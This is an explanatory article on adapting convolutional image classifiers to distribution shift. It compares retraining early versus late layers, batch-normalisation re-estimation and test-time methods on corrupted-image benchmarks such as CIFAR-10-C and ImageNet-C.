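# Which layers of a convolutional network need adapting to distribution shift: early layers, late layers and the style-statistics explanation

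## What does it mean to adapt only some layers of a network?

A convolutional neural network is an image-recognition program made of many layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Training on labelled images sets the network's weights, or parameters, which are the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Accuracy usually drops when the images in use differ from the training images, for example because of fog or a new camera. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. The training data are the source, and the data in use are the target.

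In a corruption shift, noise, blur, weather or compression degrades the images, but the correct labels stay the same. This is a type of covariate shift, which Xiao and Snoek (2024) define in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* as a change in the input distribution, p(x), that leaves the relation between input and label, p(y|x), unchanged. In label shift, by contrast, some classes become more or less common, but the kinds of images within each class don't change.

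One can retrain the whole network on target images, or retrain only a few layers and freeze the others, which means keeping their weights at the values already learned. Target images are often scarce, and labels for them scarcer. Training fewer weights reduces the risk of overfitting, or fitting the quirks of a small sample, but it is hard to know which layers to retrain.

### From pixels to objects

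A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern appears at each position. The next layer applies its own filters to all these channels. The network also shrinks the maps at several points, so each position in a later map draws on a larger patch of the original image.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet, over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They projected the strongest responses of individual channels back into pixels to see what each channel responded to. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. Channels in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in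 the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. Small shifts and rotations of the image changed the first layer's output drastically but the top layer's much less.

Most of the experiments on adapting single layers use a later design, the residual network or ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. Its layers come in small units of two or three. Each unit computes a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on F(x) + x, an arrangement that makes very deep networks easier to train. The units form stages, and the maps shrink from one stage to the next while the channels multiply. He and colleagues use "building block" for the small unit. In work on adaptation a block is usually a whole stage, and that is the sense used from here on. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, looks like this:

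| Part of ResNet-50 | Map size | Output channels | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 9,400 |
| Block 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 0.2 million |
| Block 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 1.2 million |
| Block 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 7.1 million |
| Block 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 14.9 million |
| Last layer | – | 1,000 class scores | 2.0 million |

The weight counts follow from the layer sizes that He and colleagues list. In this network, the early (or shallow) layers are the opening convolution and block 1, and the late (or deep) layers are block 4 and the last layer, which turns the final channels into class scores. These terms are relative to the network, because the smaller ResNets that researchers use on small images have only three blocks, so "block 3" is late in those networks but in the middle of a ResNet-50.

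### Batch normalisation

He and colleagues placed a batch normalisation (BN) layer after every convolution. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, had devised this kind of layer to speed up training. For a value z in channel c it computes

$$y = \gamma_c\,\frac{z-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_c$$

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the shift β are ordinary parameters, which the network learns along with its filters. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images, taken over every image in it and every position in the map. In use, the network falls back on stored averages from training, so that its answer for one image does not depend on which others happen to accompany it.

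Those stored values can stop matching the data when inputs are corrupted. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and noise raises these to 3 and 2. Subtracting the old mean and dividing by the old standard deviation gives values with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, but the next layer's weights were trained on values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error then carries through to later layers.

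Each channel thus has two measured numbers and two learned ones, and "adapting the BN layers" can refer to either pair. It helps to check which pair is adapted in a given paper.

### The corrupted test sets

Nearly all the evidence comes from one family of benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and degraded them by program in 15 ways:

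- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption in ImageNet-C has five levels of severity, which gives 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C was made in the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) used all three.

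On the CIFAR sets, researchers mostly report plain accuracy or its complement, the error rate. For ImageNet-C the customary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption type, one adds up the network's error rates E over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios is the mCE:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

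AlexNet's mean corruption error (mCE) is 100 by construction, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 that misclassifies 23.9% of clean images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50 with that mCE has an accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet-C, so its error rate there is about 61% rather than 76.7%.

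Severity matters a great deal when comparing papers, and many studies report only the worst level. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran an unadapted Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels, on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy fell from 86.9% at the mildest level to 74.9% at the middle level and 56.5% at the worst.

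Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that networks should not be trained on these images, because they wanted to measure robustness to corruptions a network had never encountered. Adaptation experiments deliberately use them this way to measure how well a network recovers from a corruption once some examples of it are available, so their scores should not be ranked with those of unadapted networks.

### Three ways to adapt

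The first way is to retrain on a small number of labelled target images, typically about 1,000 corrupted images for CIFAR-10-C or five per class for ImageNet-C. The experimenter computes the usual classification loss on these images and uses gradient descent to change the weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

BN re-estimation needs no labels and no gradients. It replaces the stored mean and variance of each channel with values measured on target images. Since a handful of images gives a shaky estimate, Schneider and colleagues mix the old and new values:

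$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of target images, and N says how many images' worth of trust the source statistics receive. With enough target images one can set N to zero. Schneider and colleagues did so across all layers of a ResNet-50 and brought its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 down to 62.2, while accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. With N at zero, about eight images were enough to beat the unadapted network. With N at 16, even a single image helped.

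Re-estimation can improve accuracy substantially with little work, but it can also reduce accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that on CIFAR-10-C it raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points on average but lowered it in a few of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time.

The remaining way uses gradients without labels, so it needs some substitute for the classification loss. Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the entropy of the network's own predictions,

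$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

where p_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability falls on one class. Tent lowers it batch by batch, by adjusting only the scales and shifts γ and β of the BN layers, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. The rationale is that confident predictions are more often correct. Nothing in the objective guarantees this for a particular image, however, and a confident mistake pushes the parameters the wrong way. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, list two dangers of long runs of such updates: errors build up, and the network loses what it learned from the source data.

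Both label-free methods are called test-time adaptation, and papers often don't separate them. Tent, for example, re-estimates the BN statistics and also takes gradient steps. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 40.8% for an unadapted 26-layer ResNet, 17.3% after re-estimation alone and 14.3% with full Tent. Guha Majumdar and Saha found gains of 12.2 points for re-estimation and 13.3 for Tent, averaged over all severities. In both studies, re-estimation alone accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the improvement. A test of which layers benefit from gradient steps therefore has to start from a network whose statistics are already up to date, because otherwise most of the measured gain will come from re-estimation.

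### The habit of retraining the last layers

For years, the standard choice was to adapt the last layers. This came from transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task. Zeiler and Fergus retrained only the final classifier of their ImageNet network on two other photograph collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, and beat the best earlier results on both.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted that first-layer filters are mostly edge detectors and blobs of colour whatever the dataset, while the last layer has one output per class and must be specific to its task. To find where features change from general to specific, they split ImageNet at random into two tasks of 500 classes each and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers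 on top for the other task. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Including layer 3 lowered accuracy slightly, and including layers 4 to 7 lowered it more.

In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues froze the first n layers of a trained network and retrained the rest from scratch on the same task. Accuracy fell when the split was around layers 4 and 5, even though the task had not changed. Neighbouring layers had evidently adjusted to one another during training in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone. When layers were transferred to a different task, this effect explained most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and task-specific features explained most of it at layers 6 and 7.

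To avoid overfitting, the practical rule is to freeze the early layers if the target set is small and those layers hold many parameters, since their features are general anyway. The rule no longer applies when there is plenty of data. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train too, the networks did better than ones trained from scratch on the target task, by 1.6 percentage points on average.

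All of this concerns new classes in clean photographs. A corruption shift keeps the same classes but alters the pixels, and there was no direct evidence that early features are general enough to leave unchanged under that kind of shift.

### Adapting one block at a time

A layerwise ablation tests which layers need adapting. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known one in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They use the term surgical fine-tuning for retraining only a small contiguous set of layers on labelled target data. The experimenter starts from the source-trained network, trains one block's weights to minimise the target loss while keeping the others fixed, and measures accuracy on held-out target images. The experimenter then repeats this from the same starting network for every other block, for the last layer, and for all layers together. Lee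 and colleagues report that on corrupted images, retraining only the first block can give higher accuracy than retraining the whole network.

When adapting only one block works best, it shows that changing that block is enough to make up for much of the shift. The corruption may still have done its damage elsewhere, because a block can compensate for problems that arise in other parts of the network.

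Block 4 of a ResNet-50 has about 70 times as many weights as block 1, so it can overfit a few thousand images far more easily. Adapting an early block might therefore work better than adapting a late one partly because the early block is smaller.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, may suit one block but work badly for another. For CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues sensibly tried higher rates for the last layer (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) than for the rest of the network (0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001). On ImageNet-C they gave the last layer the same low rates as everything else, which may have made it look worse than it needed to. Trying only three values, spaced tenfold apart, is also a coarse search.

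Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate and when to stop training by measuring accuracy on extra labelled target images, which their headline label budget does not count. For one dataset, tissue slides from several hospitals, they retrained on 100 labelled images and used another 100 to choose these settings, which doubles the number of labels needed. They tuned every block this way, so the ranking of blocks may well hold without the extra labels, but a user who lacks them should expect lower accuracy than the published figures.

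Freezing a block stops gradient descent from changing its weights, but gradient descent doesn't set the mean and variance stored by batch normalization. Unless the experimenter also fixes these statistics, a "frozen" block can keep re-estimating them from target images, and the resulting improvement is wrongly attributed to the block being tested.

The choice of test conditions can also skew an average. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C figures cover 14 corruption types, all at the highest severity. Ten are from the standard 15, and the other four are extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for other uses. The set leaves out brightness, contrast, fog, defocus blur and elastic distortion, and includes four kinds of noise where the standard set has three. It is also unclear which network produced the figures. Lee and colleagues call it a ResNet-26 in the main text, but in an appendix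 they call it the "Standard" model from RobustBench, a public collection of trained classifiers. Guha Majumdar and Saha describe that model as a Wide ResNet-28-10. Both designs have three blocks, but the Wide ResNet's blocks are many times larger.

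## With a few labelled corrupted images, which block is best to retrain?

On CIFAR-10-C, retraining the first block gives higher average accuracy than retraining any other single block or the whole network. The first block is also best on ImageNet-C, though by less than one percentage point. Both results come from Lee and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which are still the main evidence for adapting early layers to corrupted images.

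### The two corruption benchmarks

For CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues retrained a ResNet-26 on 1,000 labelled images of each corruption, with at most 15 passes over them. For ImageNet-C, they used a ResNet-50, 5,000 labelled images and at most 10 passes. They trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. They kept the best of three learning rates and ran everything with three random seeds.

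The unadapted ResNet-26 classified 52.6% of the corrupted images correctly. Retraining all layers raised this to 79.9%, and retraining the best single block raised it to 82.8%. The standard errors are 0.7 and 0.6 points, so the 2.9-point margin is unlikely to be due to random seeds. On ImageNet-C, the corresponding accuracies are 18.2%, 50.7% and 51.6%. The standard errors are 0.1 points, so the 0.9-point margin is probably real too, but it is much smaller than the gain of more than 32 points from either kind of retraining.

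Lee and colleagues also report mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C of 61.7 for retraining the best block and 62.8 for retraining all layers. They compare these with 76.7 for an unadapted ResNet-50, but that figure covers all five severities while theirs cover only the worst, so the comparison probably understates how much retraining helped. For the same reason, the 61.7 isn't comparable with the 62.2 that Schneider and colleagues reached without labels.

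Lee and colleagues also retrained all layers on CIFAR-10-C with an L1 penalty proportional to how far each weight moves from its source value. Accuracy reached 81.7%, which recovers 1.8 points of the 2.9-point advantage without singling out any block. Much of that advantage may therefore come from changing the network less. On ImageNet-C, however, the same penalty lowered accuracy to 48.8%, below ordinary retraining of all layers.

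The other run unfroze the network gradually, starting from one end. Starting from the first layers gave 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and starting from the last gave 78.8%. On ImageNet-C, the two orders gave 50.7% and 49.8%. Both schedules eventually train every layer, so the number of weights trained is less likely to explain the difference. This suggests that adapting the early layers itself helps on these images, though only by a point or two.

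### Results for each block and corruption

Lee and colleagues show the scores of individual blocks only as plotted points. Kaplun, Gurevich and colleagues (2023) repeated the CIFAR-10-C experiment in *Less is More* and reported every score as a number. They used the same public model and the same 14 corruptions at the worst severity. For each corruption, they retrained on 1,000 labelled images and tested on the other 9,000. They tried five learning rates and averaged five runs. The rows below are sorted by how much retraining only block 1 gains over retraining everything, from the largest gain to the largest loss.

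| Corruption | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Pixelation | 85.8 | 83.6 | 78.5 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Spatter | 89.4 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 80.4 | 86.8 |
| Saturation | 91.7 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 88.1 | 87.3 | 80.0 | 41.7 | 86.4 |
| Zoom blur | 89.2 | 89.1 | 85.5 | 68.7 | 87.8 |
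| Motion blur | 86.7 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 72.9 | 85.5 |
| Frost | 84.2 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| Snow | 84.8 | 84.3 | 82.2 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| Speckle noise | 78.4 | 74.8 | 71.1 | 51.5 | 77.8 |
| Shot noise | 77.0 | 74.2 | 69.9 | 46.4 | 77.6 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 70.8 |
| Glass blur | 69.9 | 71.5 | 67.8 | 55.2 | 72.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 72.7 | 71.0 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
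| **Average** | **82.0** | **80.4** | **76.6** | **61.2** | **81.1** |

The ranking of the blocks is mostly consistent across corruptions. Block 1 is the best single block for 12 of the 14 corruptions, and block 2 beats it only on motion blur and glass blur. On every corruption, block 3 does worse than block 2, and the last layer does worse than all three blocks. The last layer is by far the smallest part of the network, with a few thousand weights at most. If small parts did best because they overfit less, the last layer should have done well, so size alone can't explain why block 1 does best.

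The lead over retraining everything is less reliable. It shrank from 2.9 points to 0.9 in the repeat, and it disappears for four corruptions. Glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels at random, and the four kinds of noise are in the last five rows of the table. On shot noise the deficit of 0.6 points is within the variation between runs, but on glass blur and Gaussian noise retraining everything is more than two points better. These are also among the corruptions where accuracy is lowest after any kind of retraining. Saturation is at the other extreme, with all the choices within about two points of one another, and even retraining the last layer alone is slightly better than retraining the whole network.

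### Combining early and late layers

Choosing a single block is coarse, because each of the three blocks consists of four residual units. Kaplun and colleagues searched over these units instead. They first retrained each unit separately and kept the one that gave the best accuracy. They then repeatedly added whichever remaining unit improved accuracy most, and stopped when no addition helped enough. They measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, using each fifth of the 1,000 labelled images in turn as the test set, so selecting the units required no further labels.

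This search reached 84.2% accuracy on average, 2.2 points above retraining block 1 and 3.1 above retraining everything. Most of the improvement over block 1 comes from the noise corruptions and glass blur, where it averages 5.1 points, compared with only 0.6 on the other nine corruptions. Retraining block 1 therefore already gets nearly all the accuracy that a good selection of units can get on weather, compression and blur other than glass.

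For all 14 corruptions, the search first selected the last or second-to-last unit in the network, then added units from the beginning and middle. Kaplun and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that adjusting the first layers is enough for corrupted images.

That seems to conflict with their table, where block 3 is the worst of the three blocks, but the table compares whole blocks rather than single units. Channels double from one block to the next, so a unit in block 3 has about 16 times as many weights as a unit in block 1. One early unit may therefore be too small to make the necessary correction, even if four together are large enough. Retraining one late unit may help, while retraining all four overfits. Kaplun and colleagues also retrain the last layer along with whatever units they select, which could favour a late unit as the first choice. The published figures aren't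 enough to choose between these possible explanations.

The best set of layers to retrain need not be contiguous. Kaplun and colleagues tested every pair of units in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 when adapting it to clean CIFAR-10 images. The best pair was unit 2, in the first block, and unit 14, in the last. Surgical fine-tuning could not have found this pair because it retrains one contiguous block at a time.

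### Changed subgroups and changed labels

Lee and colleagues ran the same comparison on five other distribution shifts, and retraining an early block was no longer best. In Living-17 and Entity-30, both built from ImageNet, the classes stay the same but their contents change. For example, the "vegetable" class contains different vegetables in the source and target data. CIFAR-Flip keeps the CIFAR-10 images and reverses the numbering of the labels, so class 0 becomes class 9 and so on.

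The remaining two involve spurious correlations, associations in the training data that a network can use but that don't hold in general. In the Waterbirds source data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond hair is associated with gender. The target data contain every combination equally often.

| Shift | Unadapted | All layers | Best block | Which part was best |
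|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First block |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First block |
| Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | A middle block |
| Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | A middle block |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
| CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

The first two rows repeat the corruption results for comparison. Experiments on all the other shifts except CIFAR-Flip used a ResNet-50. The two subgroup shifts had 50 labelled images per class, and each spurious correlation had 400 in total. The unadapted scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so they probably measure accuracy on the worst combination of class and background (Waterbirds) or class and gender (CelebA), rather than average accuracy.

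Lee and colleagues suggest that each shift alters one step in the process that produces images and labels, so only the corresponding part of the network should need to change. For example, corruption alters local pixel patterns but not the objects, and a change of labels leaves the whole image unchanged. They support this explanation with proofs for two-layer networks and a test on deliberately damaged blocks.

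The evidence for this pattern is strongest at the output end. CIFAR-Flip has the largest margin in the table, 7.9 points, but it is an artificial case because the features are already right and the last layer only has to connect them to different class numbers. CelebA's margin of 4.0 points is more informative. The margin on Waterbirds is only 1.9 points, with a standard error of 1.2 on each score. For middle blocks, the only real evidence is Entity-30, because the 0.4-point difference on Living-17 is smaller than the standard error of the score for retraining all layers.

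The advantage of early layers in this table depends on the kind of shift. With the same ResNet-50 design, retraining the first block works best on ImageNet-C, while retraining the last layer works best on CelebA. Selective retraining also helps little when the model already makes few errors. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026), retraining three of seven layer groups in an image classifier that was already 95.5% accurate fixed 55 errors and caused 49 new ones.

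### The effect of having more labels

Freezing layers helps less when labelled data is plentiful. Lee and colleagues varied the CIFAR-10-C target set from 10 images, one per class, to 10,000. Retraining only block 1 matched or beat retraining the whole network across this range, but the gap narrowed as the number of images grew.

Kaplun and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that training moves the weights only a short distance Δ from their starting values, so that the network's output changes almost linearly with the weights. With m labelled images and r trainable weights, the gap between performance on the training images and on new ones is then at most of the order of

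$$\frac{\sqrt{r}\,\Delta}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If one instead trains at most k of the network's L layers, chosen by the search described above, and these contain r′ weights, the bound becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{r'}\,\Delta\,\log(kL)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The logarithm is there because the same images are used both to choose the layers and to train them. Block 1 of a ResNet-50 has about 0.2 million of the network's 25 million weights, so if one chooses that block in advance and Δ stays the same, the bound is about 11 times smaller than for the whole network. As m grows, both bounds shrink towards zero and the difference between them matters less.

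The bound covers only overfitting. It doesn't say whether the chosen layers are able to fit the new data in the first place, and that can matter more. Kaplun and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to clean CIFAR-10 images by retraining one of its 16 residual units together with a new last layer:

| Labelled images | First unit | Seventh unit | Last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.1 | 62.9 | 74.4 |
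| 500 | 78.0 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| 1,000 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| 5,000 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| 10,000 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 91.5 |

With 100 images, retraining the last unit beats retraining the first by 26 points, even though the last has about 60 times as many weights. Early units become competitive only as the data grow. On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, block 1 does well even with one image per class. The results differ because here the network has to learn new classes from undamaged photographs. A shortage of labels therefore favours early layers when the images are corrupted and the classes are familiar, but not in general.

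### The effect of the optimiser

Lee and colleagues also report that selective retraining has a smaller advantage with AdamW than with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain form of gradient descent. AdamW is a variant of Adam that handles weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) as a separate step. They compared the two only on vision transformers, which have a different design from convolutional networks, using hospital tissue slides and satellite images.

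On the tissue slides, retraining only the best part of the network beat retraining all of it by 3.3 points with SGD but by only 0.5 with AdamW. But AdamW had also produced a much better source model, with 96.2% accuracy before adaptation compared with 86.2%, so there was little left to gain. On the satellite images, the margin for the same transformer grew from 6.0 points with SGD to 16.9 with AdamW, because retraining everything with AdamW was unstable and left the network worse than before. For a larger transformer, retraining everything was slightly better than retraining any single part.

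For convolutional networks the evidence is indirect. Kaplun and colleagues, who use AdamW as their standard optimiser, found that retraining the best block beat retraining all layers by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C. Lee and colleagues had found a margin of 2.9 points with Adam. In the repeat, retraining all layers did 1.2 points better and retraining the best block did slightly worse. The repeat also tried learning rates at closer intervals, which may have provided a more suitable rate for retraining all layers. The published figures don't separate the effects of these two changes, but a margin that differs by two points between such similar set-ups is not a firm basis for choosing one block over the whole network.

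### One label at a time

One result appears to support the opposite conclusion. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (September 2026) found in *WISE-ATTA* that the classifier head (the last layer) was the safest part to update with labelled data. Their network adapts while in use. Images arrive in batches of 64, and on each batch the method adapts the normalisation layers without labels, much as Tent does. For some batches it also obtains the correct label of one image and takes a second gradient step to reduce the classification loss on that image.

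Huzaifa and colleagues applied this second step to different parts of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in turn. Performance was most stable when they updated only the head, and error rose sharply when they updated the later convolutional blocks. They suggest that gradients from so few labels distort features the network learned in its original training, so their method limits the labelled step to the head and the normalisation layers.

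Late convolutional blocks are a poor choice in both studies. The last layer is the worst choice in the CIFAR-10-C table, at 61.2%, but the best in the study by Huzaifa and colleagues.

The most likely reason is that in the 2026 experiments, the normalisation layers have already adapted before the labelled step. A last layer can only reweight the features that reach it. If noise has shifted the channel means and variances throughout the network, those features are badly distorted and reweighting them recovers little. With Gaussian noise, retraining the last layer alone gives 41.1%. Adapting the normalisation layers first removes much of the distortion, so a small correction to the class boundaries can help, and retraining only the last layer can't damage the features.

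Figures from the earlier work fit this account. Wang and colleagues' 26-layer ResNet reached 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after re-estimation alone, without labels, which is about what Lee and colleagues obtained by retraining the best block with 1,000 labels. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues' 14 corruptions are harder for an unadapted network than the standard 15. But it raises the possibility that retraining block 1 largely repairs damage that re-estimation would have repaired without labels. The 61.2% accuracy for the last layer also suggests that the frozen blocks in that experiment kept their old statistics, since re-estimating them would probably have raised accuracy much further.

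The amount of supervision also differs. Lee and colleagues pass repeatedly over 5,000 labelled images of each ImageNet-C corruption, so the peculiarities of single images largely average out. Huzaifa and colleagues take each labelled step on one image. In their main experiments they obtain a label for half of the batches, or about 390 labels per corruption on ImageNet-C. With these labels, a ResNet-50 that was reset between corruptions reached 47.7% accuracy at the worst severity. That is not far below the 51.6% that Lee and colleagues report, and it includes predictions made early in the stream, before the network had adapted much.

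Learning rates may also explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues tuned the rate for each block, whereas Huzaifa and colleagues list one rate per dataset, and a rate that suits the head could be too high for the much larger block 4. Huzaifa and colleagues also test on drawings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs, which differ from the training images in ways mostly unrelated to corruption.

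A direct test would be to re-estimate the normalisation statistics throughout the network, then retrain each block separately on 1,000 labelled images. If block 1 still performed best, the case for adapting early layers would be much stronger. If all the blocks performed equally well, most of the advantage measured for block 1 in 2022 would be due to normalisation.

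## Can retraining the first layer undo a corruption?

If a corruption is a fixed, reversible linear change to the image, a new first layer can undo it exactly, so that the network responds as if the images were clean, while a new last layer may not help at all. Lee and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks. Real corruptions fit these conditions only loosely, and random noise doesn't fit them at all.

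### Reversible corruptions in a two-layer network

The network in the proof takes a list x of d numbers, such as pixel values, and computes

$$f(x)=v\cdot\phi(Bx)$$

The matrix B holds the first layer's weights, one row for each of k hidden units. The function φ, called ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The last layer's weights v combine the hidden values into the network's prediction, which is a single number instead of a class. The loss is the squared error, and Lee and colleagues assume that training on the source data has reduced it to exactly zero.

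Suppose a corruption turns every input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and leaves the correct output y unchanged. If one replaces B with BA⁻¹, the network computes

$$v\cdot\phi(BA^{-1}Ax)=v\cdot\phi(Bx)=y$$

The first half of Proposition 1 is that for every invertible A, some first layer brings the target loss to zero. The second half is that for some A, no choice of v does. The proof of this uses a corruption that flips the sign of every input, and source data for which Bx is always positive. After the flip, all the hidden values are negative, so ReLU turns them into zeros and the output is zero whatever v is.

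A smaller change can do the same harm. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden unit, and the correct output is relu(x₁). The trained network has first-layer weights B = (1, 0) and output weight v = 1. If the corruption swaps the two inputs, (3, −1) arrives as (−1, 3). Changing the first-layer weights to BA⁻¹ corrects this. A swap is its own inverse, so BA⁻¹ = (0, 1), and the hidden unit outputs relu(3) = 3, which is correct. With B frozen, the hidden unit outputs relu(−1) = 0, and no v can turn that into 3.

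The derivation doesn't depend on what comes after Bx, so the same substitution works in a network with fifty more layers, provided the first layer can be set to BA⁻¹.

Proposition 2 covers the opposite case, where the inputs stay the same and the correct outputs change from y to ty for some number t. This is different from label shift. Replacing the last layer's weights v with tv gives zero loss, but retraining only the first layer can fail. For example, if t = −1 and all the weights in v are positive, the correct outputs are negative, but a positive combination of ReLU values can't be negative. The paper's main text misprints the loss from retraining only the first layer as zero, while the proof in the appendix correctly has it above zero.

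The failure in Proposition 2 occurs only when t is negative. For positive t, relu(tz) equals t·relu(z), so replacing B with tB works just as well as replacing v with tv. So even in this model, a change at the output doesn't always require a new last layer.

### Blur, pixelation and noise

Lee and colleagues include brightness shifts and Gaussian blur among the corruptions their model covers. Multiplying every pixel by a constant is linear. Adding a constant is not linear, but a first layer with a bias term can subtract it. Where a corruption only rescales and shifts each channel, normalisation can correct it exactly. But strong brightening can push different shades to the same maximum pixel value, and no layer can then separate them.

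A blur that is mathematically reversible can still be hard to reverse in practice. Suppose a heavy blur reduces the contrast of the finest detail in an image by a factor of 1,000, so the inverse has to amplify that detail by 1,000. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, and a rounding error of half a level would become an error of 500 levels.

Lee and colleagues point out that pixelation is not invertible, because it replaces each small square of pixels with a single value. A new first layer B′ can still restore the source function if B′A = B, and such a B′ exists whenever the hidden units do not depend on anything the corruption removes. For example, if a corruption replaces both x₁ and x₂ with their average, a new first layer can recover a unit that computes x₁ + x₂, but not one that computes x₁ − x₂. Pixelation likewise removes fine edges but keeps coarse shapes, which may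 be why retraining only block 1 beat full retraining by one of its largest margins on pixelation.

Retraining the first layer cannot fully undo noise. The network receives x + ε, where ε is new for every image, so no fixed B′ can subtract it. A first layer can only reduce the noise. For example, a filter that averages 25 pixels cuts independent noise to a fifth of its size, but it also blurs the image. Glass blur has no fixed inverse either, because its pixel swaps are random. Retraining block 1 compared worst with retraining everything on noise and glass blur, which is consistent with the model. JPEG compression fits the model less well, because it is neither linear nor reversible and yet gave block 1 its largest lead.

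Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, tested more directly whether changing one layer can repair the rest. They use "measurement shift" to mean a change, such as a new scanner, after which a network only needs to recover its old features, not learn new ones. Their method, which uses no labels, saves histograms of the network's final features on source images, then adjusts the weights until the histograms on target images match.

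One experiment used handwritten characters with a corruption called "crystals" and a small network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The corruption markedly changed the distribution of activations in every layer. Updating only the first layer made the distributions in all later layers closely match those from the source data again. This is good evidence that adapting one early layer can repair damage that appears throughout a network. It comes from one corruption of simple images, though, and matching distributions don't guarantee that each image gets its old features back.

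In the same paper, Eastwood and colleagues adapted every layer except the classifier on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 92.3% on Gaussian blur, from 27.7% to 85.9% on Gaussian noise, and from 51.3% to 80.3% on glass blur. Accuracy probably stayed lower on noise and glass blur because these corruptions destroy information that no layer can recover. The limits of a single layer can't explain the gap, since nearly the whole network was adapted.

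### What a small filter can represent

The first layer of a convolutional network can't always equal BA⁻¹, because it applies the same small filters at every position. If x₁ and x₂ in the swap example are the red and blue values of each pixel, a convolution can undo the swap by exchanging its red and blue weights. It can't undo a swap of two particular pixels, because the correction would have to apply only at those pixels.

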